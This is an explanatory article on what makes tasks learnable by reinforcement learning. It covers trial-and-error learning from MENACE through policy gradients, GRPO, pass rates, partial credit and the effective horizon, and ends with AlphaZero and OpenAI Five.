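# What makes a task learnable by reinforcement learning: feedback, number of attempts and clear scores

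## How does a machine learn by trial and error?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well, without ever being shown the correct action. Many of the core ideas came from studies of animal learning, and researchers have since applied them to board games, video games, robot control and the large language models behind chatbots. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, call the method a central part of how developers now train language models. Reinforcement learning has produced superhuman play in some games but has achieved very little on tasks that people manage with a few weeks of practice.

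One of the earliest machines to learn by trial and error was MENACE, a player of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) that Donald Michie and Roger Chambers built from 304 matchboxes in 1961. Each box stood for one layout of the grid that the machine could face on its turn, and held coloured beads, one colour for each free square. To choose a move, the operator found the box for the current layout, shook it, and played the square that matched the bead that rolled to the front. After a win, the operator returned every bead used in that game to its box along with three more of the same colour. After a draw, the operator returned each bead with one extra, and after a loss, the operator kept the beads. Michie played the optimal strategy against the machine, and after about twenty games it was drawing consistently.

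The standard terms of reinforcement learning apply to this machine. The beads make up its *policy*, the rule by which a system chooses its next action; in modern systems the policy is usually a neural network. An *action* is one move. An *attempt*, also called a trial, episode or rollout, is one complete game, from the empty grid to the result. The *reward* is the number given for an attempt or a step, which training is meant to increase. Here it is three beads for a win, one for a draw and minus one for a loss. The *horizon* is the number of steps, or the time, between an action and the reward used to judge it. It is zero for a winning final move, but as many as eight more marks may follow an opening move before the reward is given.

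MENACE also has an obvious flaw. After a win, every move it played earns three extra beads, including any blunder that the opponent failed to punish. Working out which of many actions caused the final result is the problem of *credit assignment*. MENACE deals with it only through repetition, since over many games blunders turn up in losses more often than good moves do.

Yang and colleagues describe how the terms of reinforcement learning apply to a language model. The situation is the prompt plus the text the model has produced so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), the attempt is the whole response, and the policy is the model itself. The reward is typically zero at every token until the last, when a check on the final answer or a separate scoring model supplies a number.

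### Reinforcement learning and supervised learning

Most machine learning works differently. In *supervised learning*, the system trains on examples that come with the right answer, such as a photograph with the label "cat" or a sentence with its actual next word. Whatever the system guessed, training can adjust it directly toward that answer. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, learned this way from structures that biologists had already determined.

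A reinforcement learner finds out only how well its own answer did. Szepesvari's *Why you should work on reinforcement learning* identifies this partial feedback as the difference from supervised learning. For a question with a thousand possible answers, one supervised example gives the correct answer, while one failed attempt rules out a single answer and gives no hint about which of the remaining 999 to try.

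The learner's own behaviour also determines what data it gets. A system that always repeats whatever has worked best so far can settle on a mediocre option because its one try at the best option went badly. To avoid this, it has to keep trying actions that look worse, which means giving up some reward. This trade-off doesn't arise when someone else has collected the examples.

Reinforcement learning needs some way to recognise a good result, but it doesn't need anyone who knows the right answer. AlphaZero, for instance, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without human games to copy.

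### The policy gradient

A neural network has no beads to add. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, usually written θ. *Policy gradient* methods shift these parameters so that actions from above-average attempts become more probable and actions from below-average attempts less so. For one attempt, the change is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (r-\bar r)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{actions taken})$$

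Here r is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the average reward, and π_θ(actions taken) is the probability the policy gave to the actions it took. The ∇ term is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. If the reward is above average, the bracket is positive and the parameters move in that direction, and if it is below average, they move the opposite way. A larger gap between the reward and the average produces a larger step.

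The logarithm comes out of a short calculation. Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is the sum over all possible attempts y of π_θ(y) · r(y). A change in θ alters the probabilities and leaves the reward of any given attempt as it was, so the gradient of the sum is

$$\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) \;=\; \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\; r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

The right-hand side weights each attempt by how often the policy produces it, so it is an average over the policy's own attempts. A system can estimate it by making some attempts and averaging the results.

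Subtracting r̄ reduces noise without altering the expected direction of change, since probabilities sum to one and cannot all rise together. Suppose poor attempts score 100 and good ones 101. Without the subtraction, every sampled attempt gets a strong upward push, which makes the one-point difference hard to detect. Subtracting r̄ gives the good attempts a small push up and the poor ones a small push down.

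The average has to come from somewhere. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now one of the two dominant methods for language models, which takes it from the attempts themselves. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer counts relative to its group. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25. Each success gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failure gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Other results for the same eight attempts look like this:

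| Successes out of 8 | Mean reward | Each success gets | Each failure gets | Total upward push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |

If all eight attempts fail, every number is zero, so the parameters do not change and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight succeed, but this matters less because the model can already solve the problem.

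The original GRPO also divides each number by the standard deviation of the group, which turns +0.75 and −0.25 into about +1.73 and −0.58. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) leaves out this division because it inflates the weight of rare successes. With the division, a single success among 64 attempts would get a weight of nearly 8, compared with just under 1 from subtraction alone. Neither version provides a learning signal when every attempt in a group fails.

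How often that happens depends on the *pass rate*, the probability that one attempt by the current policy succeeds. With pass rate p and K independent attempts, the chance that all fail is (1 − p)^K. For groups of 16, *I-SDPO* (2026) gives this chance as 18.5% at a pass rate of 0.1, 2.8% at 0.2 and 0.33% at 0.3. At a pass rate of 0.01, about 85% of groups contain no success.

These empty groups are common in practice. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics. They found that 28–45% of training batches carried no signal because the attempts had all failed or all succeeded, even though the checker had scored every answer accurately. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's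 relative performance. Weak models fail more problems outright whatever the reason for their weakness, which explains some of that correlation. He and colleagues provide better evidence of cause. They added made-up reward values to the uniform groups, which shifted the average and so gave the real attempts non-zero numbers, and accuracy rose by 4 to 6 percentage points.

### Value functions

Many systems learn a *value function* alongside the policy, which estimates how much more reward the current policy will earn from a given situation. For noughts and crosses, it could be a table of the estimated chance of winning from each layout, starting at 0.5 wherever the game is still undecided. When play moves from a layout worth 0.5 to one worth 0.9, the learner raises the earlier number part of the way toward the later one, say to 0.54. Over many games, information about wins spreads back from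 the final moves to the opening. A good or bad move then causes a sharp change in value long before the game ends, so the learner gets feedback sooner.

A system can also use a value function to choose actions, without a separate policy. Szepesvari gives the example of a grasping system from Google Brain and X, in which seven robots made 580,000 attempts with a yes-or-no reward for lifting an object. A network learned to predict the value of possible movements from the camera image, and the system searched for the movement with the highest predicted value. After some further training, it succeeded in 96% of its attempts to grasp new objects.

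According to *DeepSeekMath*, the value function for a language model is typically another model of about the same size as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train one that is accurate at every token, because usually only the last token receives a score. This is why GRPO uses the group average instead. However, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO assigns the same value to every token in an answer. A wrong step in a successful solution is therefore reinforced as much as the step that corrected it, as lucky blunders were in the matchboxes.

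### Two senses of "gradient"

People sometimes object that a bare yes-or-no reward gives a learner "no gradient" to follow. The objection runs together two different things.

The policy gradient exists for any reward, however crude, because the calculation above differentiates only the network and uses the reward as a multiplier. The policy has to change smoothly with the network's parameters, but the reward can come from a test suite, a stopwatch or a person's yes or no.

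A task has a *slope toward the goal* when slightly better attempts score slightly better. For example, two locks might each have four dials of ten digits. The first opens only on one combination in 10,000. Three correct digits score the same as none, so a learner has no reason to keep them. The second lock clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct digit, so anyone can open it in at most 40 tries. A network could compute a policy gradient for both locks, but on the first, eight random attempts have less than one chance in a thousand of including a success, so nearly every update would be zero.

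In the simplest policy, a single parameter sets the pass rate p through a logistic (S-shaped) curve. The gradient of the expected reward is then exactly p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a pass rate of one half, 0.19 at one quarter, and about 0.001 at one in a thousand. The mathematical gradient stays above zero as long as p does, but at low pass rates it is very small, and a realistic number of attempts will usually all fail.

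Changing the task can restore the learning signal without changing the reward. Beliaev trained small language models on hard mathematics problems, many of which they failed on every attempt. He gave the model the opening part of a correct solution and had it write the rest, which was still scored only as right or wrong. The model succeeded more often with longer openings, so he adjusted their length during training to keep the pass rate near one half, then removed them entirely. On new problems attempted without help, a model with 0.6 billion parameters had 2.1 times the accuracy of one trained with ordinary GRPO using the same amount of computation. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the factor was 1.6.

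The trick requires a correct solution to take openings from. Mathematics training sets come with worked solutions, but nobody has one for a company that does not exist yet or a research programme whose outcome is unknown. Such goals also allow few attempts, and it may take years to judge the result, and people may still disagree about it. The update rule would still run on whatever numbers it received. We need to explain which features of a task determine whether the loop of attempt, score and adjustment produces a capable system, and how far people can supply those features where a task lacks them.

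## How many attempts does it take to learn a task?

If every attempt at a task succeeds with the same probability p, called the pass rate, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. A pass rate of one in a thousand therefore means about a thousand attempts on average, though the actual number varies widely. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) for small p. After 1/p attempts, a learner still has a 37% chance of having seen no success, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3/p attempts.

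This estimate treats p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, as constant. With a pass-or-fail reward, that is reasonable up to the first success, because a group of attempts that all fail does not change the policy. The estimate is also a minimum for learning the task, because one success shifts the probabilities only slightly.

### Why long tasks have low pass rates

If a task needs H correct steps in a row, and the policy gets each one right with probability q, the pass rate is p = q^H. With q = 0.5 and H = 20, that is one in 1,048,576. With q = 0.9, the same 20 steps all come out right about one time in eight. The average number of attempts before the first success grows like this:

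| Chance of getting each step right | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 1,024 | 1.05 million | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 8.2 | 38,000 |
| 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Doubling the number of steps squares the pass rate, so a rate of one in a thousand becomes one in a million. Small differences in the starting policy therefore have large effects, which is one reason training on text first helps language models so much.

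Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find task length. If each step succeeds with probability q, a policy has probability s of completing a task of about ln(s)/ln(q) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that gives 7 steps at q = 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. Improving from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a single-step test, but it makes the longest task the policy can complete at those odds ten times longer.

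The formula assumes that q stays constant, that the steps are independent and that the policy never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested language models on a task that needs no planning. The model gets a list pairing common five-letter words with numbers. Each turn then names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B made almost no errors on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. This was partly because its own errors stayed in the text it was reading. When the researchers planted more errors in that text, accuracy on later turns fell further. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. For the others, q^H calculated from first-step accuracy overestimates the chance of success.

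*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) measured step accuracy and whole-task success for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Given a correct history, the model chose the right next action 42.5% of the time in 4-step tasks, 36.9% in 8-step tasks and 35.9% in 16-step tasks. Working alone, it completed 10% of the 4-step tasks and none of the longer ones. The formula predicts success rates of about 3%, one in 2,900 and one in 13 million for the three lengths. The 4-step result is higher than predicted, perhaps because the successes were concentrated in easier tasks. At 16 steps, a reward for finished tasks would give this model nothing to learn from. But supervised learning on 50 worked examples of 16-step tasks, containing 800 actions in all, raised its step accuracy to 99.4%. The examples included the late steps that the model would never have reached by itself.

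### What partial credit is worth

A 12-digit version of the four-dial lock has 10^12 combinations. Without clicks, a search has to try half of them on average. If the lock clicks after every third correct digit, the search splits into four searches of 1,000 combinations each, so it never takes more than 4,000 tries. Each digit is still as hard to guess as before, but the clicks reduce the maximum number of tries by a factor of 250 million.

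| The lock responds after every | Separate searches | Most tries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 digits (it opens) | 1 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| 6 digits | 2 | 2,000,000 |
| 4 digits | 3 | 30,000 |
| 3 digits | 4 | 4,000 |
| 1 digit | 12 | 120 |

The first click reduces the work the most. A single click at the halfway point cuts it by a factor of 500,000, while going from four searches to twelve cuts it by a factor of only 33.

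Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, gives the general bounds for a task with A possible actions at each of L steps, where only one sequence earns the reward and any wrong action leads to failure. If the learner sees nothing that shows how far it has got, the number of attempts needed grows at least in proportion to A^L. If k recognisable landmarks divide the task into segments the learner can master separately, the number falls to roughly k × A^ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the longest segment. The clicking lock is the case A = 10, L = 12, k = 4 and ℓ = 3.

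Because ℓ is in the exponent, the longest stretch without feedback largely determines the total number of attempts. A lock that clicked only for the first three digits could still take a billion tries for the other nine. In Liao's simulations, the learner sometimes missed a landmark, which merged two neighbouring segments and raised the number of attempts back toward A^L. On the 12-digit lock, missing one click replaces two searches of 1,000 combinations each with one search of a million.

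People can build partial credit into a task by rewarding intermediate results, but those rewards have to reflect real progress. If a combination lock clicked on wrong digits, a learner would settle on them just as readily as on the right ones.

### From attempts to time

A million attempts take 12 days at one second each and 114 years at one hour each.

| Length of one attempt | 1,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
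|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 1 minute | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 6 weeks | 114 years |
| 12 hours | 1.4 years | 1,370 years |
| 1 year | 1,000 years | 1,000,000 years |

The 12-hour row is realistic for current AI agents, since *EdgeBench* (2026) studied five leading models over 12-hour runs. The agents could submit work repeatedly during a run and improve on their best score, so they got feedback long before the run ended. A task that returns only one result after 12 hours is much harder to learn from.

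Running copies in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of attempts or the total machine time, materials or staff time they require. A thousand copies get through a million one-hour attempts in six weeks.

Running many copies of a task in parallel doesn't shorten any single attempt, which limits how fast training can go. Each round of attempts uses the policy improved by the previous round, so the rounds have to happen in order. Training with 200 updates takes at least 200 hours if each attempt lasts an hour, and at least 200 years if each lasts a year, however many copies run at once. Running copies is also only possible when the task can be duplicated, as a computer program can.

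Keeping early attempts short also saves time. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains agents to research questions by searching and using other tools over up to 75 turns. Early in training, extra turns mostly prolonged attempts that were already failing. The method therefore starts with a lower turn limit and raises it as the policy improves, so early attempts take less time and each provides more learning signal.

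### The effective horizon

By this arithmetic, reinforcement learning should fail on many tasks where it works well. In the first 50 time steps of the Atari game Freeway, the player chooses among three actions at each step. In the worst case, a task of that size takes more than 10^25 steps of play to solve, but two standard methods solve this one in fewer than 1.5 million. To explain such gaps, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, studied what a learner can find out from random play.

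Suppose a player tries each available action many times, acting at random afterwards until the game ends, and then picks the action with the highest average reward. Choosing every action this way was optimal in about two-thirds of the benchmark environments the researchers examined. Random play is a bad way to finish a game, but it does better from good positions than from bad ones, and that difference can be enough to tell them apart.

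Their planning algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), extends this by looking k actions ahead:

1. List every possible sequence of the next k actions. With A actions available at each step, there are A^k of them.
2. For each sequence, make m attempts that begin with it and continue at random to the end, then average their rewards.
3. Take the sequence with the highest average and fix its first action permanently.
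4. Move on one step and repeat, until all T steps of the task have a fixed action.

The algorithm does this T times, each time making A^k × m attempts of T steps, so it uses T² × A^k × m steps in total. That equals T² × A^H if H = k + log_A(m). The *effective horizon* is the smallest H that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. Roughly, it is how far ahead a planner must search exhaustively if it uses random play to evaluate everything beyond that point. The number of steps grows exponentially with H instead of with the full length T.

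Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with one right option and one wrong one. If the only reward is for getting all 20 right, random play after a correct first step succeeds about once in 524,000 attempts, and after a wrong first step it never succeeds. Telling the two first-step options apart therefore takes hundreds of thousands of attempts, and the effective horizon is close to the full 20 steps. If the reward is instead the number of correct steps, still given only at the end, a correct first step raises the average reward from 9.5 to 10.5. Chance in the other 19 steps typically moves the result by about 2.2 points, so 50 attempts per option will identify the better one about 99 times in 100. Learning all 20 steps this way takes about 2,000 attempts.

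The reward comes equally late in both versions, so the delay cannot explain the difference in difficulty. Only the second version gives more reward to attempts that get closer to the goal.

Random play can also mislead. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, give the example of a race with two trails. The ridge trail forks, and one branch leads quickly to the finish while the other ends in a chasm. The forest trail always reaches the finish, but it is slower, and a runner who takes it wins only three times in four. Random play favours the forest because a runner who chooses at random at the fork wins only half the time by the ridge, even though one who knows the way always wins by it. Looking two steps ahead corrects the mistake but requires trying every pair of actions. When a good opening move helps only if several skilled moves follow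 it, k has to be larger still.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested how well the effective horizon predicts training results in 155 environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels from the Procgen benchmark and 33 on simple grid worlds. All were small enough for a program to list every possible state. The researchers ran two standard methods for five million steps in each environment. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a policy gradient method, found an optimal policy in 95 environments. DQN (deep Q-network), which learns the value of each action, did so in 117.

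Among the environments that PPO solved, the number of steps predicted from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual number, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. For DQN it was 0.74. The worst-case formula reached only 0.24 for PPO and 0.15 for DQN. Predictions of whether training would succeed, also based on the effective horizon, were right 86% of the time for each method. Always guessing "yes" would have been right 61% of the time for PPO and 75% for DQN. Two older measures reached 85% for DQN, so the effective horizon was clearly better at this only for PPO. Its step estimates were typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN, which is too rough for planning a budget, but the worst-case formula was typically off by a factor of more than ten billion.

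In these environments the same action in the same state always had the same effect. The analysis also ignores generalisation, which means applying what a learner found out in one situation to a similar one. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by the same group, addressed both limits. The researchers added a 25% chance at each step that the previous action would repeat, and GORP then solved only 26 of the 155 environments. A new version, which uses a neural network to generalise from random play, solved 69, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN. Where both PPO and DQN succeeded, the new version did as well 85% of the time, and where both failed it never succeeded. The researchers tuned its settings for each environment separately, which probably makes its results look better, but the pattern of failures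 supports their explanation.

*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models solving mathematics problems. There, each token leads to a new text, nothing happens by chance and the answer is either right or wrong. The paper proves that under these conditions it is always optimal to choose the action with the highest success rate under random play. An action has a success rate above zero only if some continuation works, so a player who follows this rule never enters a dead end while a way through remains. The rule is also optimal for the silent 12-digit lock, but random play succeeds there only once in 10^11 attempts after a correct first digit, so nobody could make enough attempts to apply it. The paper's practical method starts from a trained language model, which makes successes far more common.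 On competition problems, the method raised the accuracy of single answers by 8.2 percentage points over existing methods.

Calculating the effective horizon requires a complete table of the task's states, which is rarely available outside small games. Simpler ways to predict difficulty have had mixed results. *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) tested two other measures based on random behaviour, using simulated robot arms. One rated a two-jointed arm as easier to control than a one-jointed arm, and the other rated an all-or-nothing reward as easier to learn from than a reward that rose as the arm neared its target. *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (Conserva, Sasso and Rauber, 2025) found that measures calculated from a table of states are poor predictors on their own, because they leave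 out how the state appears to the learner. The effective horizon is also calculated from such a table, so it may have the same limitation.

### How many successes are enough?

Learning a task takes more than one success. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many successes a training run needs before the agent learns a rare but correct action.

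Researchers built a world of short text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a locked chest blocks the exit, and a key and a hammer lie beside it. The key normally works four times in five, but occasionally the lock has changed and only the hammer works. Every failure produces the same message, so a single failure with the key could mean bad luck or a changed lock. If 5% of locks have changed, the probability that this one has rises to 21% after one failure with the key and 57% after two. The best policy is to switch to the hammer after the key fails twice.

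The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. They mixed in games by a second player who switched tools too late, which let them vary how often the models saw a timely switch, from one in 23 decisions after two failures to one in 23,000. They then applied a simple form of GRPO, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a limit of four to seven moves. A standard run had 200 updates of 512 attempts each, or 102,400 attempts in total.

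The results were close to all or nothing. The models faced nine test rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools on none of the rules, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some. A successful run picked up a general habit of trying the other tool after repeated failure. In one such run, the model never tried the other tool for a particular rule during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

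When the original games showed the switch in one in 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. Training reduced the model's small initial probability of making the switch by between a quarter and a half. The key still worked most of the time, so it kept earning rewards, which made the model less likely to use the hammer. The assumption that p is constant fails in such cases. A learner with a familiar action that works fairly well can become less likely to try a better one before it has seen the better one succeed often enough.

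The expected number of *successful groups* predicted whether a run would succeed. A successful group is a set of attempts at the same problem in which at least one attempt switches and wins. The researchers could calculate this expected number from the model before reinforcement learning began. With about 35 expected successful groups, a run had a 50% chance of learning to switch. The chance was 10% with about 10 groups and 90% with about 80.

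With the same total number of attempts, nine of ten runs succeeded with groups of 4, but only one of ten with groups of 256. Larger groups did worse because they spread the attempts over fewer problems, which left fewer groups that could succeed. At 256 attempts per problem, the budget covers only 400 problems. If 5% of locks have changed, about 20 of those problems reward the switch, so a run can expect at most about 20 successful groups. Further successes within a group add little because the first already pushes the policy in the right direction.

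Several further tests varied how a run spends its attempts:

- **Repeating problems.** Showing the same 400 problems eight times each, which also means eight times as many attempts, raised the successes from one run in ten to all ten. Repetition helped even with the number of groups held fixed. Six of ten runs succeeded when each problem appeared once, and all ten when each appeared 32 times, because the chance of a winning switch grew faster on problems that the model had practised.
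- **Larger budgets.** At one in 232, where no run had succeeded, the researchers tried four and eight times the budget. Fifteen of 20 runs then learned the switch, against a prediction of 15.1. For a switch ten times rarer, the count implies about 40 times the original budget for even odds.
- **Restarting.** Splitting one long run into several fresh starts wasted progress. The number of successes out of ten fell from nine with a single run to seven, five and three with two, four and eight starts.
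- **More updates.** Spreading 1,600 problems over four times as many updates made no difference, with six of ten runs succeeding either way. This is encouraging for parallel training, since it suggests that many attempts can share one update without loss if they cover different problems.

When successes are very rare, almost every successful group of attempts contains only one success, so the expected number of successful groups is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the pass rate, p. At a pass rate of one in a million, getting 35 successful groups would take about 35 million attempts. If each attempt lasted an hour and they ran one after another, that would take about 4,000 years.

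The figure of 35 applies to this puzzle world and training recipe. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues changed the recipe in twelve ways. With a lower learning rate, for example, a run needed two to three times as many successful groups. The number of successful groups still predicted success better than the number of attempts or problems in every case, but they could not use their formula to predict the threshold for recipes outside the range they had fitted. The puzzles use an artificial language, the largest model had 85 million parameters, and the study covers only one kind of decision and one family of training methods. The researchers also tested OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary language model with 7 billion parameters, on the puzzles. It won only 60% of the normal games, mostly because it gave invalid replies, so they could not yet test the count on it.

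## Why did board games and video games suit the method?

A computer can play a game of chess against itself in about three seconds, with a clear result at the end. Running many games in parallel fits tens of millions of attempts into a working day, which helps explain why board games became reinforcement learning's best-known success. But speed wasn't their only advantage, since reinforcement learning failed for years at some video games that ran just as fast.

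In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol after learning partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go without human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then extended the approach to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with AlphaZero, which started from random play and was given only the rules.

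### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero uses one neural network. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for every move, written p, and a number v that estimates the final result for the player whose turn it is. The network starts with random parameters, so at first both outputs are worthless. Training repeats four steps:

1. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each one follows a line of play to a position that the search has not yet examined. The network's v for that position, or the real result if the game ends there, then counts toward the average value of the moves that led to it.
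2. The program counts how many simulations began with each move and turns the counts into probabilities, written π. It picks its move at random according to π, and does the same for both sides.
3. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program attaches z to every position in the game, as +1 where the winner was to move and −1 where the loser was.
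4. The program adjusts the network so that v moves closer to z and p moves closer to π.

The search improves on the network's own choices because it looks at what follows them. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, write out the rule that MuZero, a later program in the same family, follows inside a simulation. At each position it takes the move a with the highest value of

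$$Q(a) + C\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that went through the move, P(a) is the network's probability for it, N(a) is how often the search has tried it, and N is the total for all moves. C is a factor that grows slowly with N. A move's second term shrinks each time the search tries that move. A move that the network favours therefore gets the first simulations, but the search turns to other moves if that move leads to poor positions.

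Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search tries the first move, finds a strong reply for the opponent, and spends most of its effort on the second. The final visit counts of 160, 560 and 80 give π = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). Training moves the network's probabilities toward π, so the next search starts from better guesses and can look further ahead along good sequences of moves.

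The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, combines these aims:

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the player went on to win and the network had predicted v = 0.2, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term is smallest when p equals π. In the three-move example it is about 1.18, and it would fall to 0.80 if the network matched the search exactly. The last term, scaled by a small constant c, penalises large parameters, which helps prevent the network from fitting chance patterns in the data.

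The matchbox machine MENACE reinforced every move that the winner had made, including the blunders. In AlphaZero, by contrast, the game's result z trains only the prediction v, while the search provides the targets for the move probabilities. A game of 80 moves provides 80 targets for choosing moves, along with one result. Both main terms of the loss work like supervised learning, with a target for every position, except that the program produces the targets itself.

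Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, in 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. They used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate games and 64 newer ones for training.

| Game | Games played in training | Total training time | Search time per move | Program overtaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 0.04 seconds | Stockfish, after 4 hours |
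| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 0.08 seconds | Elmo, in under 2 hours |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 0.2 seconds | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, after 8 hours |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that relied on evaluation rules refined by hand over many years. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

Training took so little time because it ran on many processors. On a single processor, AlphaZero's 44 million chess games, at about three seconds each, would have taken four and a half years. Ye and colleagues estimate that a human professional who plays five games a day would need 11,500 years to play 21 million games. At that rate, AlphaZero's chess training would take about 24,000 years.

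### What a board game supplies

The rules of chess specify exactly what every move does, when the game is over and who has won. AlphaZero had these rules as a program, so it could compute the exact position after any move and the result of any finished game without having to learn how. Early in training, when its value estimates, v, were still uninformative, simulations that reached the end of a game still returned correct results.

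A board also resets instantly. Losing a game does no harm, and the next one begins from the same starting position. The search relies on resetting too, because it returns to the current position 800 times before every move to try different continuations. The result of a finished game is also clear. Some games between weak players could continue indefinitely, so the researchers stopped very long chess and shogi games and counted them as draws.

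A game does not by itself provide a suitable opponent. A beginner that trained against the chess engine Stockfish would lose every game and so get no learning signal. *Self-play*, in which the learner plays against itself, solves this. Two equal players win equally often, so apart from draws the win rate stays near one half, where the signal is strongest. The opponent improves at the same pace as the learner, so the task gets harder without anyone designing harder exercises.

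AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best version so far, and replaced that version only when a new one won more than 55% of games against it. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest parameters. It also added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, so that it would sometimes examine moves it had learned to give a low probability.

### A harder game: Dota 2

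In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each team sees only the area around its own units, whereas chess players see the whole board. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, which learned the game mainly by self-play. A typical Dota 2 game lasts 45 minutes and requires about 20,000 decisions, compared with roughly 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. For each decision, OpenAI Five had between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero.

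OpenAI Five used no tree search and learned with PPO, an ordinary policy gradient method, on a very large scale. Training took 180 days, spread over ten months, and each update used one to three million time steps of play. In April 2019 the system beat the world champions, Team OG, two games to none. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games.

That win rate counts 3,140 abandoned games among the system's 7,215 wins, though the human players were probably losing many of those games. Twenty-nine teams beat the system, 42 times in all. The matches also used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts made some decisions, such as which items to buy. Even so, the result showed that self-play could work over thousands of decisions with much of the game hidden.

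Dota 2's long games caused a problem that chess had not. At first, the machines played whole games before passing on the data. By then the policy had been updated thousands of times, and Berner and colleagues found that learning from such old play was often useless or harmful. In the final system, the machines sent data after every 256 steps, or about 34 seconds of play. A stretch that short rarely contains a win or a loss, so the learner needed other feedback.

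The researchers therefore rewarded intermediate results that human players generally consider good. A win earned 5 points, destroying a tower between 2.25 and 4.5, and each unit of gold 0.006, while a hero's death subtracted 1 point. They also subtracted the opposing team's average reward, so that both teams could not gain at once. They wrote the list of rewards at the start of the project, using their own knowledge of the game, and changed it little afterwards.

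Berner and colleagues tested how much these extra rewards mattered by running a smaller experiment that rewarded only the final result. The system learned much more slowly than with the full list of rewards, but it still reached 155 on a skill scale where random play scores 0 and a lead of about 8 points means winning 80% of games. A hand-written program scored about 105, and the version that beat the world champions scored 254 after a far larger training run. Self-play helps to explain how the system could improve without the extra rewards, because half of all attempts earned the reward for winning, even though it came very late.

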